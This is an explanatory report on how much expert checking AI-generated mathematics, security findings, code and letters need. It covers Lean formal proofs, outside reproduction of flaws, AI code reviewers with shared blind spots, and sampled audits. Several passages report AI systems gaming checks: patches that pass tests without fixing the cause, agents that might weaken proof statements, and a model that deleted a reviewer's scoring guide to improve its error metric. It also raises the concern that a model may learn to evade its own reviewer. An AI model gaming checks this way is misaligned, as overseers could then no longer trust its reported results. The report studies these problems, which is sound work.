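OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had settled Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had shown that a square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for a fixed ε above zero. In the version that nine mathematicians published as *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed value above zero makes the conjecture false.

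The mathematicians worked from an ordinary written proof, which had to be checked by reading it. OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check it, and he was soon convinced. Will Sawin saw that a construction using many prime numbers needed only one, and the group wrote a simpler and more general proof. Not all of them checked every step, and Timothy Gowers writes that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail.

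The proof was also unusually easy to check. Victor Wang, another of the nine, notes that the argument fits in a few pages and people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

Melanie Matchett Wood comes closest to estimating the labour involved. She believes that the same experts could have found a counterexample themselves in about the time they spent reading and thinking about the model's, if someone had asked them to look. Nobody had, because most people thought the conjecture was true.

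*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later formal version, a Lean proof of 14,831 lines that takes two older theorems as given. The researchers compared their statements of those theorems with the original papers by hand, so this version needed some specification review too.

### August: Lean checks the proofs

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, from sphere packing to the mathematics behind some encryption. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments using roughly $2,000 of computation at public prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI says it takes responsibility for the results being correct, which is part of a reviewer's job that a proof checker cannot take over.

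Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 MB and the statements, which OpenAI put in separate files, at 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. Since Lean had confirmed the proofs, people had to read only the statements.

The ratio of 379 shows that the statements are short, but it doesn't measure how much reading Lean saved the experts. Without Lean, referees would have read the manuscripts, not 20.6 MB of Lean code. The manuscripts leave out most of the detail that Lean requires. Measuring how much work the proof checker saved would require timing referees.

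The statements are also harder to review than their length suggests, because they contain the 218 custom definitions that Kallel and El Louadi counted. The statement about non-sofic groups has only three, but the one about spherical codes has 60 and the one about the closest vector problem has 40, including its own definitions of a Turing machine and the complexity class NP.

One of the home-made definitions is of "property (T)", which concerns all the ways a group can act on certain spaces. The Lean version considers only spaces from one level of Lean's hierarchy of types. To decide whether this leaves out anything important, a reviewer has to understand both property (T) and Lean's hierarchy. The definition is part of a 223-line statement, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's work for the right reader. But they also say the right reader is a specialist in von Neumann algebras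 who reads Lean fluently and is willing to spend days on another organisation's claim. Very few people fit that description, and producing more proofs with AI doesn't increase their number.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest using definitions from Lean's shared library wherever they exist. The files might get longer, but reviewers would have fewer unfamiliar terms to judge.

OpenAI recorded the review status of the whole project as "agent-reviewed". As Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge, this doesn't prove that no person read the statements. But as far as the record shows, no expert had checked them, and that was the part of the checking that most needed an expert.

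### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results quickly became controversial. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build a larger object, called a von Neumann algebra, from any group. Different groups often give the same algebra, but Alain Connes conjectured that the algebra determines the group for one class of groups. OpenAI's model disproved this by constructing infinitely many different groups in that class that give the same algebra.

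To belong to the class, a group must have property (T) and meet the "infinite conjugacy class" condition, which requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates. Within a day of the release, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups failed this condition. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted it, and commentators found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. The critique also appeared to be machine-written, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. Someone then audited the critique's revision history, and some participants asked language models which side was right. Kallel and El Louadi wrote that the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later.

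Kallel and El Louadi use the episode to argue that a formal proof can't settle what a statement means. That is true in general, but this objection was about something Lean had checked. By their own account, the formal statement includes the infinite conjugacy class condition, defined in the standard way. Lean accepted a proof that the groups meet it. They say the open question was whether the supporting lemmas apply to the groups the model constructed, but Lean would have rejected a proof that applied those lemmas to the wrong groups.

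Another definition, such as the one for property (T), could still have contained a mistake. But anyone who could read Lean and knew the condition could have answered the critique by reading a few lines. People spent weeks on the argument partly because they didn't use the formal proof they had.

Other research soon made the dispute less important. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how a mathematician named Zhou, working independently with GPT-5.6 Sol, found two different groups in the class with the same algebra. One such pair is enough to disprove Connes's conjecture, so it would still be false even if OpenAI's statement turned out to have a faulty definition. Zhou's work doesn't reproduce OpenAI's stronger result about infinitely many groups.

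Follow-up research can serve as part of specification review. Another mathematician, Song, proved a stronger version of OpenAI's result on the closest vector problem. If both papers define the problem the same way, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's. Researchers do this work because they want new results, so counting all of it as effort spent on checking would be misleading.

### The September audit

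Sienicki and Sienicki's audit brings together 18 assessments of the ten results, with one to three for each result. None of the assessments found an error in a principal result that held up under further scrutiny.

The reviews varied a lot in depth. Reviewers of the sphere-packing result recalculated an important constant and checked signs and scaling, but didn't work through every estimate. The result on Connes's conjecture received only one assessment, which judged the main construction sound. Other reviewers focused on how a proof was organised, whether it gave earlier researchers enough credit, or whether the manuscript matched the Lean statement. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the 18 documents don't represent 18 independent reviewers or a full human reconstruction of the proofs.

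They aren't independent of the project either. They organised it, contributed to some of the assessments and used AI to help write the audit.

The most serious remaining concern was about Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which gives the largest possible volume for certain shapes. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and another asked for major ones because several steps in the manuscript were too compressed to check. Neither found an error. Lean had already checked a complete proof, so the compressed steps mainly make the argument harder for people to understand.

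A different objection was a reviewing mistake. The manuscript on quantum games included a condition about the probability of losing a round, written with a bar over the symbol for winning. Software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about the probability of winning. The objection made sense for the altered formula but not for the one in the manuscript. Sienicki and Sienicki, who had contributed to that assessment, withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

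Human review therefore creates extra work when reviewers raise false alarms. It also duplicates the proof checker's work, since some of the reviewers were going through steps that Lean had already confirmed in a more detailed form. That can be worthwhile if they want to understand the proof or improve the manuscript, but proof checking saves labour only if people trust it enough to stop rechecking the same steps.

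### October: a formal proof in a day

By October, translating a new proof into Lean had become a small part of the time needed to publish it. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is about how long waves can stay sharply focused. OpenAI had a proof on 18 October and a formal version in Lean the next day, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. OpenAI then spent a week consulting outside experts and working out how to share the result, and published both versions on 26 October.

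People outside AI companies can work at a similar speed. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), the mathematician Scott Armstrong describes translating several research results into Lean with collaborators over two or three weeks. Translating one of them, Armstrong's 145-page paper with Vlad Vicol, took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines of Lean.

Armstrong gives one AI agent the source papers and asks it to organise the project. That agent maps out which statements depend on which others, and up to 12 other agents write the Lean code. A cheap model gets about 80% of its work right, and stronger models fix the rest. The agents write the most important statements first and "freeze" them, so that no agent can later weaken a statement to make it easier to prove. Armstrong can leave the agents running unattended.

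Formal proofs used to take years, and *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) gives two examples. Flyspeck, the formal proof about packing balls, took more than 20 people ten years. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which checked a theorem by Peter Scholze, took a large group from December 2020 to July 2022.

The comparison is rough, because these are different theorems and all the figures are for elapsed time. Armstrong's 36 hours include many when only agents were working, and don't show how long a person spent giving instructions or reading statements. As an author of one of the papers, Armstrong was also unusually well placed to judge whether the Lean version stated the results correctly.

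Most of this saving is in work that mathematicians would never have done. They formalised very few papers by hand because it took so long. For an ordinary paper, a referee read the manuscript instead, so the saving in expert review is much smaller than the difference between 36 hours and ten years.

### Does the total amount of human work fall?

Kallel and El Louadi claim that the total work of verifying a result would stay unchanged even if proof checking took no effort. They argue that the work moves to reviewing the specification, which referees used to do in passing as they followed the proof.

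They are right that somebody still has to review the statement, but they measured bytes and definitions, and the claim is about hours. Total hours would stay the same only if reviewing a statement alone took as long as reviewing the statement and the proof together. That is unlikely for a long paper, since they describe the Connes statement as an afternoon's work.

The claim is more plausible for short proofs. The unit distance argument is only a few pages long, and a specialist might read it faster than a Lean statement with 22 custom definitions. OpenAI's report on the Navier–Stokes equations, by contrast, is 166 pages long. Formalising and checking that result in Lean took 17 hours, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, and review by mathematicians was still incomplete when they wrote. The saving is probably largest for long proofs whose statements use standard definitions.

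Even if the expert work per result falls, the total can rise because AI produces many more results. OpenAI released 372 results at once on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had withdrawn three and repaired 14 by 10 October. Only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

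As a hypothetical example, suppose a referee needs 40 hours to check a paper by hand, and reviewing the specification takes 8 hours when there is a Lean proof.

| Release | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| 10 results, all checked by hand | 400 |
| 10 results, all with Lean proofs | 80 |
| 372 results, all checked by hand | 14,880 |
| 372 results, 156 with Lean proofs | 9,888 |
| 372 results, all with Lean proofs | 2,976 |

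In this example, a Lean proof saves 80% of the work on each result, but checking 372 results with Lean proofs still takes over seven times as long as checking ten by hand. Most of the 9,888 hours go to the results without Lean proofs. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that OpenAI planned to add more Lean proofs to the collection as it obtained them.

Real figures on checking time are scarce. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of the respondents who gain time from AI, 46% spend over a quarter of that gain checking its output, so most of them seem to keep at least three quarters of the time they gain. But the survey relies on self-reported time and covers AI use in general rather than formal proofs.

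A proper test would give two groups of specialists the same papers. One group would review each paper as usual, while the other would get the Lean proof and review only the statement and whatever parts of the manuscript they needed to understand it. The researchers would record everyone's hours, including time spent on false alarms. They would also plant faulty statements and proofs to find out whether the faster group missed more, since a group could save a lot of time by reading carelessly.

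Companies could provide useful data even without an experiment. Kallel and El Louadi want them to report how many problems they tried, how many hours people spent formalising and reviewing the statements, who reviewed them, and which definitions are custom. OpenAI provided some of this information in October. By Leech and colleagues' count, the 372 results came from about 4,000 attempted problems.

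### Making somebody responsible for the statement

Specification review can easily be missed because it is nobody's job. Kallel and El Louadi propose a named role for it, separate from refereeing the proof. The reviewer would need to know both the subject and Lean, and would get credit and, where possible, payment. Journals that accept formal proofs would record who reviewed the statement.

They also suggest giving each result one of four assurance levels:

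1. A proof checker has accepted the proof.
2. The statements are also in separate files, ready for review.
3. A named expert has reviewed the statement.
4. Somebody has also argued in print that it matches the original question.

They put the August results at level 2. They put the May result effectively at level 4 because mathematicians had explained in print how the argument answered Erdős's question, even though the result had no formal proof when those mathematicians published their version.

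The mathematicians who reviewed the May proof had it before OpenAI announced it, though Kallel and El Louadi describe the review as taking a single day, which makes the August delay look worse. The mathematicians' reference list records a visit to a web page about the problem on 9 May, 11 days before the announcement. OpenAI had found qualified people and given them time to work. It could do the same for a formal statement, which suggests that the August delay was partly a matter of planning.

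Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose a different scale for checking an argument. Its four grades, from lowest to highest, are no complete check, a check by the authors or their collaborators, a check by an independent expert, and a formal proof. The August results would get the highest grade on this scale but only the second of four on Kallel and El Louadi's. Tian and Narayanan are grading the reasoning, and they say somebody must still compare the formal claim with the published theorem. A journal would do better to report both grades, because a single label such as "verified" would hide this difference.

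### Understanding is separate work

Mathematicians read proofs to learn whether a theorem is true, why it is true, and what else the method can do. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine who wrote about the unit distance proof, asks of any AI proof whether it has taught people something new about the problem. His answer here is a qualified yes. The proof showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

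A formal proof does little to provide this kind of understanding, and automating formalisation may remove one source of it. Lee describes how people formalising a sphere-packing proof by hand found a more direct argument because they wanted to avoid a very technical section. An AI agent that can write hundreds of thousands of lines in two days has less reason to look for such an argument unless somebody asks it to.

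OpenAI now treats explanation as a separate stage. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. It has also promised to fund workshops on major AI results.

Mathematicians have already started this work, ahead of the workshops. The 6 October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, troublesome exceptions in number theory, don't exist. Within weeks, people were publishing increasingly simple versions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Ben Green of Oxford found an especially elegant one in conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, cut the proof to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly, but asks an AI model for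 the main ideas, tries to fill in the details alone, and goes back with questions when stuck.

This takes a lot of expert time, but counting it as verification would make proof checking look less useful than it is. These mathematicians could work on the ideas without each first having to check that hundreds of steps were correct. Wood, who took part in the May review, thinks the profession needs to plan how to maintain a high level of human understanding as AI does more of the research. If universities and journals reward only new theorems, mathematicians may have little reason to use the time saved by proof checking to explain existing ones.

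## How far do tests and AI reviewers go where there is no formal proof?

Without a full specification, the insurance company can still run weaker checks on its letters and software. The table lists five, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Check | Example | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | An AI system claims the company paid a bill twice, and gives both payment records | The company paid twice | Whether it paid other bills twice |
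| Reproduction | An AI system reports that a negative claim amount crashes the payment software, and gives the steps | The software crashes | How much the crash matters |
| Test suite | The software calculates the right payment for 100 sample claims | Those 100 payments are right | Every other payment |
| Source lookup | A script finds the clause quoted in a letter in the customer's policy | The quotation is genuine | Whether the clause applies |
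| AI reviewer | A second model finds nothing wrong with a letter | The model found no error | Whether there is one |

### Certificates

If an AI system claims that 8,633 isn't a prime number, it can supply the factors 89 and 97 as a certificate, and anyone with a calculator can multiply them to check the claim. The check is as conclusive as a proof, but it covers only that one answer.

Certificates are best at showing that something exists. Two records are enough to establish a double payment, but no pair of records can show that there were no other double payments. Expert reviewers mostly want to know that a letter contains no errors, and there is rarely a short piece of evidence for that.

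A certificate can also prove something other than what people need to know. Anthropic uses its AI models to look for security flaws in open-source software, and publishes a code called a hash for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that anyone can later recalculate the hash from the full details. A match shows that the details are the ones Anthropic originally recorded, but not that the flaw is real.

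### Reproducing a reported flaw

If a security report describes a flaw only in words, the software's maintainers have to study the code to check whether the description is right. If the report includes an input meant to trigger the flaw, they can run an isolated copy of the program on that input and see whether the flaw appears. This lets them separate true reports from false ones much faster.

After a successful reproduction, the maintainers still have to decide whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, whether somebody has already reported the problem, and how serious it is. Then they have to fix it. A failed reproduction doesn't rule out the flaw, which may appear only on certain computers or with certain settings.

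Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce its models' findings, judge whether they are real and write reports for the maintainers. It sends other findings without this check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for all of them. The table shows the totals for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
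| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Anthropic had also not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws, because it lacked the capacity.

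In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck reports a less favourable count, with only 217 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger marked "fixed". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the rest into 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries.

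VulnCheck counts about 4% of the flaws reported to maintainers as fixed, while Anthropic counts 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to Anthropic counting every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws.

The backlog is large by either count and is still growing. According to dashboard text copied by Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. The share patched has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460.

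Some of these reports are probably wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck found that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 reports it had published, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but the firms count duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix as real, and curl is only one project.

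The AI's rating of a flaw's severity seems less reliable than a reproduction of the flaw. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers who trusted Claude's ratings would have too many flaws marked urgent to know which to fix first.

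Anthropic writes in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. Its new service scans projects that sign up and lets their maintainers sort through the results, which relieves Anthropic's bottleneck by giving maintainers more of the work.

Cornelißen's own project takes a slower approach, double-checking every flaw and reporting it with evidence that maintainers can follow. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The project is tiny and the figures are its own, but they suggest that fewer, better reports may lead to a higher share of fixes. Neither project has published how many hours reproduction saves.

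### Why code can pass tests and still be unusable

After a developer fixes a flaw, rerunning the input that exposed it shows whether that input still causes trouble. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that this test can be misleading. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws, and few of the patches fully worked. Some passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. For example, if a claim of −£100 crashes payment software, a patch that rejects only −£100 would pass the test, but a claim of −£200 would still crash the software.

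Adding more tests helps, but randomly chosen tests often miss rare errors. If the software miscalculates the payment on one claim in 1,000, testing it on 100 randomly chosen claims will miss the problem about 90% of the time.

METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, to study what tests miss. As Epoch AI explains, an AI system gets the code and a description of the problem, and its solution has to pass two sets of tests. One set checks that the problem is gone, and the other checks that everything else still works.

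METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of the changes had passed the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of those 265. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others had more serious faults: they broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

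The "roughly half" includes an adjustment for disagreement between reviewers. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose changes won approval 34% of the time would score 50%. The unadjusted approval rates for AI changes are lower.

Each model in the study had only one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, which put it at a disadvantage. However, the models did not have to write their own tests, which these projects normally require. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's models may do considerably better.

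A failed test was more informative than a pass. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they would have accepted a failed change for only one of the problems. But tests can be too strict in other cases. OpenAI warns in an analysis of coding benchmarks that developers often write tests to confirm one particular solution, so a different but equally good one may fail.

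An earlier study gives a rough idea of how much work remains after code passes its tests. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects, and its code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of the changes, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. Of the four that had passed, all lacked adequate new tests, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the task required.

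| | Average time |
|---|---|
| Original developer does the task by hand | 78 minutes |
| Person repairs AI code that passed the tests | 26 minutes |
| Person repairs AI code, whether or not it passed | 42 minutes |

Starting from code that passed the tests might therefore save up to 52 minutes per task, minus the time to review it. The repair times are METR's subjective estimates, and the 26-minute figure is based on only four changes.

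Test suites also need reviewers, because tests, like specifications, can share a misunderstanding with the code if the same agent wrote both. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of AI agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Maintainers may skip these reviews because they think a bad test can't break the program.

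### Looking up sources

Looking up a source can show whether it exists, whether it contains the quoted passage, and whether the passage supports the claim. Software can usually check the first two. Searching each cited case for the words quoted from it would have flagged the apparently invented passages in Sullivan & Cromwell's filing.

The third question usually requires judgement, as with the letter about floods sent to the customer with the burst pipe. An expert has to read the clause alongside the claim, but doesn't have to find the clause.

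Even a simple text-matching test can reject correct answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that checks whether an AI has picked out the right passage from a contract. The system counts the words that appear in both the AI's passage and the expert's, divides by the number that appear in at least one of them, and requires a score of at least 50%. If the expert marked a 20-word clause and the AI quoted only the nine words that matter, the score is 9 ÷ 20, or 45%, and the AI fails despite being right. Wahi saw correct answers fail this way because they left out standard wording. A stricter test gives experts more false alarms to deal with, while a looser one lets more altered quotations through.

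### What an AI reviewer adds

An AI reviewer can judge whether a clause applies, but its approval is weaker evidence than a passed test because the reviewer can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict.

OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every change to its internal code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how they decide whether a comment is worth a programmer's time:

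value of a comment = chance it is right × cost it would save − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, a programmer needs 10 minutes to check an AI reviewer's comment, and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes. Checking a comment that has a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 30 − 10 − 2.5, or 17.5 minutes. Checking saves time on average only if the comment has more than about a 23% chance of being right.

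For its AI code reviewer, OpenAI prioritised precision (the share of comments that are correct) over recall (the share of bugs found). It reasoned that programmers will ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. The reviewer's precision varies because developers can set it to report only serious problems with high confidence, or all suspected problems. Letting it read the whole codebase and run programs, instead of reading only the changed lines, improved both precision and recall.

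This choice suits ordinary software better than high-stakes work. If a missed bug took 1,000 hours to deal with, the same formula would make a comment worth checking even if it had a 0.025% chance of being right. An organisation with that much at risk should accept many more false alarms and use more expert time to check them.

OpenAI's programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. This rate doesn't measure precision, because people can ignore good comments and act on bad ones. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes dismissing comments as wrong and discovering only after an hour of investigation that they were right. OpenAI also reports fewer merged changes that later need bug fixes, but neither of OpenAI's results measures how much expert time the reviewer saves.

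The main risk is that human reviewers will rely too much on the AI reviewer. Trębacz said that people at OpenAI had already started treating its approval as verification. If programmers read less carefully, they could miss some errors they used to catch, much as breast-screening readers found fewer of the cancers that AI had not flagged.

### Faster decisions in 207 projects

The largest study of AI code review suggests that using AI speeds up decisions without making review better. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed changes from 207 GitHub projects between 2022 and 2026. They compared each project's reviews before it used generative AI, after it adopted simple AI reviewers, and after it adopted agents that can explore the code and run tools.

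Adopting agents went with faster decisions in two of the three groups of projects:

| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 lines before AI | With agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Quickly, starting with agents | 32% | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| Quickly, starting with simple AI reviewers | 22% | 5.4 | No significant change |

In the faster kinds of review, an agent usually summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project merged the change, although that person had not confirmed that the fix worked.

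Zhong and colleagues assessed quality by looking for six warning signs, such as a change of over 500 lines or the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's work. Once projects had AI reviewers, at least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of reviews by humans alone and in 78% to 94% of those involving AI. Most of the difference came from repeated use of the same reviewer. A project that runs one AI reviewer on everything will almost always trigger that sign, so the higher rate doesn't show that more bugs got through.

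The study is also observational. Projects chose which changes to give to agents, and in the two groups that sped up, those changes tended to be larger. Because Zhong and colleagues divide review time by the number of lines, reviews of larger changes can look faster even if they take as long as reviews of smaller ones. To find out whether AI caused the improvement, researchers would need to assign reviewers at random and count the bugs that appeared later.

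### When the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

An AI reviewer adds little if it misses the errors the AI author makes. Suppose 2,000 of the insurance company's 100,000 letters are wrong. The company plants errors to test an AI reviewer and finds that it catches 80% of them. If it also catches 80% of the AI author's real errors, 400 wrong letters get through.

But suppose half the real errors come from misreading a policy clause, and the reviewer, built on the same model, misreads it in the same way. The reviewer misses all 1,000 of these letters and 20% of the other 1,000, so 1,200 get through. Adding more reviewers built on the same model barely helps:

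| AI reviewers | Wrong letters if misses are independent | Wrong letters if half the errors are shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| One | 400 | 1,200 |
| Two | 80 | 1,040 |
| Three | 16 | 1,008 |

A company that assumed independence would expect two reviewers to let through 80 wrong letters, when the real number was 1,040, 13 times as many. It would do better to replace the second reviewer with a much weaker check that works differently. If that check caught only 30% of errors, but caught the errors that both reviewers tend to miss as often as any others, 840 wrong letters would get through.

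OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and it has some evidence of this problem. On a set of known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in the model's own code. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could differences between the two kinds of code. The gap seems small in everyday use, where programmers act on 46% of comments about AI-written code and 53% of those about human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

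The danger is greater when developers use an AI reviewer's scores to improve another system. Wahi describes a model that kept rewriting an AI code reviewer's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of reference reviewers. After the model deleted the scoring guide, the reviewer stopped giving usable ratings, and the software filled in 3 out of 5 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken instructions as an improvement.

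Wahi recommends letting mechanical checks overrule AI reviewers, but never the reverse. If a script finds that the sum in a letter differs from the amount in the payment system, the insurance company should hold the letter back even if an AI reviewer has approved it. This rule can't help with a misread clause, because no script checks for that.

Planted errors may not reveal shared blind spots either, since the people who invent them may not think of the mistakes the model makes. The company could check for these blind spots by having specialists read some of the letters the AI reviewer approved. Assuming the reviewer raised no false alarms, about 0.4% of those letters would be wrong if its misses were independent, and about 1.2% if half the errors were shared.

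## How much can a sampled audit say about the outputs nobody reads?

The insurance company's specialists could read a few hundred letters chosen at random and use them to judge the other 99,000 or so. An audit like this takes days of expert time instead of years, but it gives much more information about common errors than rare ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose 1% of the letters are wrong. Each randomly chosen letter then has a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that 300 are all right is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the specialists read 300 randomly chosen letters and find no errors, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, because at any higher rate they would find no errors less than one time in twenty.

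The same reasoning works for other sample sizes. The highest error rate that a clean sample of n letters leaves plausible is the solution of

(1 − error rate)^n = 0.05

When n is large, this is close to

error rate = 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can say only that the death rate is probably below 3%.

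The table applies this to the company's 100,000 letters, at five minutes per letter. Reading all of them would take 8,300 hours.

| Error rate to rule out | Wrong letters at that rate | Clean letters needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,950 | 246 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 26,000 | 2,160 hours |
| 0.001% | 1 | 95,000 | 7,900 hours |

The simple rule would require 30,000 clean letters to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. The table gives 26,000 because the sample is now a large part of the whole. If ten letters are wrong and the company reads 26,000, each wrong letter has a 74% chance of going unread. The chance that all ten go unread is 0.74^10, or about 5%. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime reports, where hearing of no burglaries from 99% of a city's residents is much stronger evidence than hearing of none from 10%.

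When an audit covers a small share of outputs, the precision of its error estimate depends mostly on how many outputs are read and very little on the percentage. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer whose output grows from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the share it audits falls from 10% to 5%. The number of audited decisions rises from 100 to 250, so a week in which the audit finds no errors now shows an error rate below about 1.2% instead of 3%. The article's warning that this weakens oversight is still partly right, because the number of wrong decisions that could have gone undetected in such a week doubles from about 30 to 60, and each wrong decision is half as likely to be caught.

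### Where audits save the most time

If 1,000 of the letters are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain only about three of them. The audit saves time by showing the company whether it needs to read the rest.

In Lijo's experiment on an AI reviewer, looking up all nine figures in a draft took 27 minutes, and a missed error took up ten hours. Checking every draft was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of them (27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes) contained an error. An audit of about 65 drafts that finds no errors is enough to show that the rate is lower. The audit takes about 29 hours, and afterwards the company can stop checking every draft.

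But if a missed error wastes 1,000 hours, a company needs to check tens of thousands of outputs without finding a single error before it can stop checking. Audits are therefore least useful for errors that are rare and catastrophic.

The same problem arises within a single long document. Suppose one of the 50 citations in a legal brief is false. A lawyer who checks ten of them at random has a 20% chance of finding it. If the brief has 100 citations, the chance falls to 10%. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) recommends that organisations either check more as AI-written documents get longer or limit the documents' length. It also proposes calculating the number of checks needed before deciding whether to release a document, check it further or withhold it.

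### When the auditors make mistakes

The rule of three assumes that the specialists notice every error in the letters they read. If they don't, the limit becomes

error rate = 3 ÷ (n × share of errors caught)

If the specialists catch 60% of errors and find none in a sample of 300 letters, the company can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. To bring that limit back to 1%, it has to read 500 letters and find no errors. If the specialists caught only 38% of errors, like the second readers of breast scans with missed cancers, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6% even if they found none in 300 letters.

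False alarms distort the result in the other direction. Suppose 0.5% of letters are wrong, and the specialists catch 60% of those but also object to 1% of the correct letters. They will report problems in about 1.3% of letters, more than double the true rate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a correction:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of errors caught − false-alarm rate)

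In this case, that gives (1.3 − 1) ÷ (60 − 1), or about 0.5%. But the company has to know how often its specialists raise false alarms. If it believed that rate was 0.8% instead of 1%, it would estimate an error rate of about 0.8%, and auditing more letters wouldn't fix the mistake.

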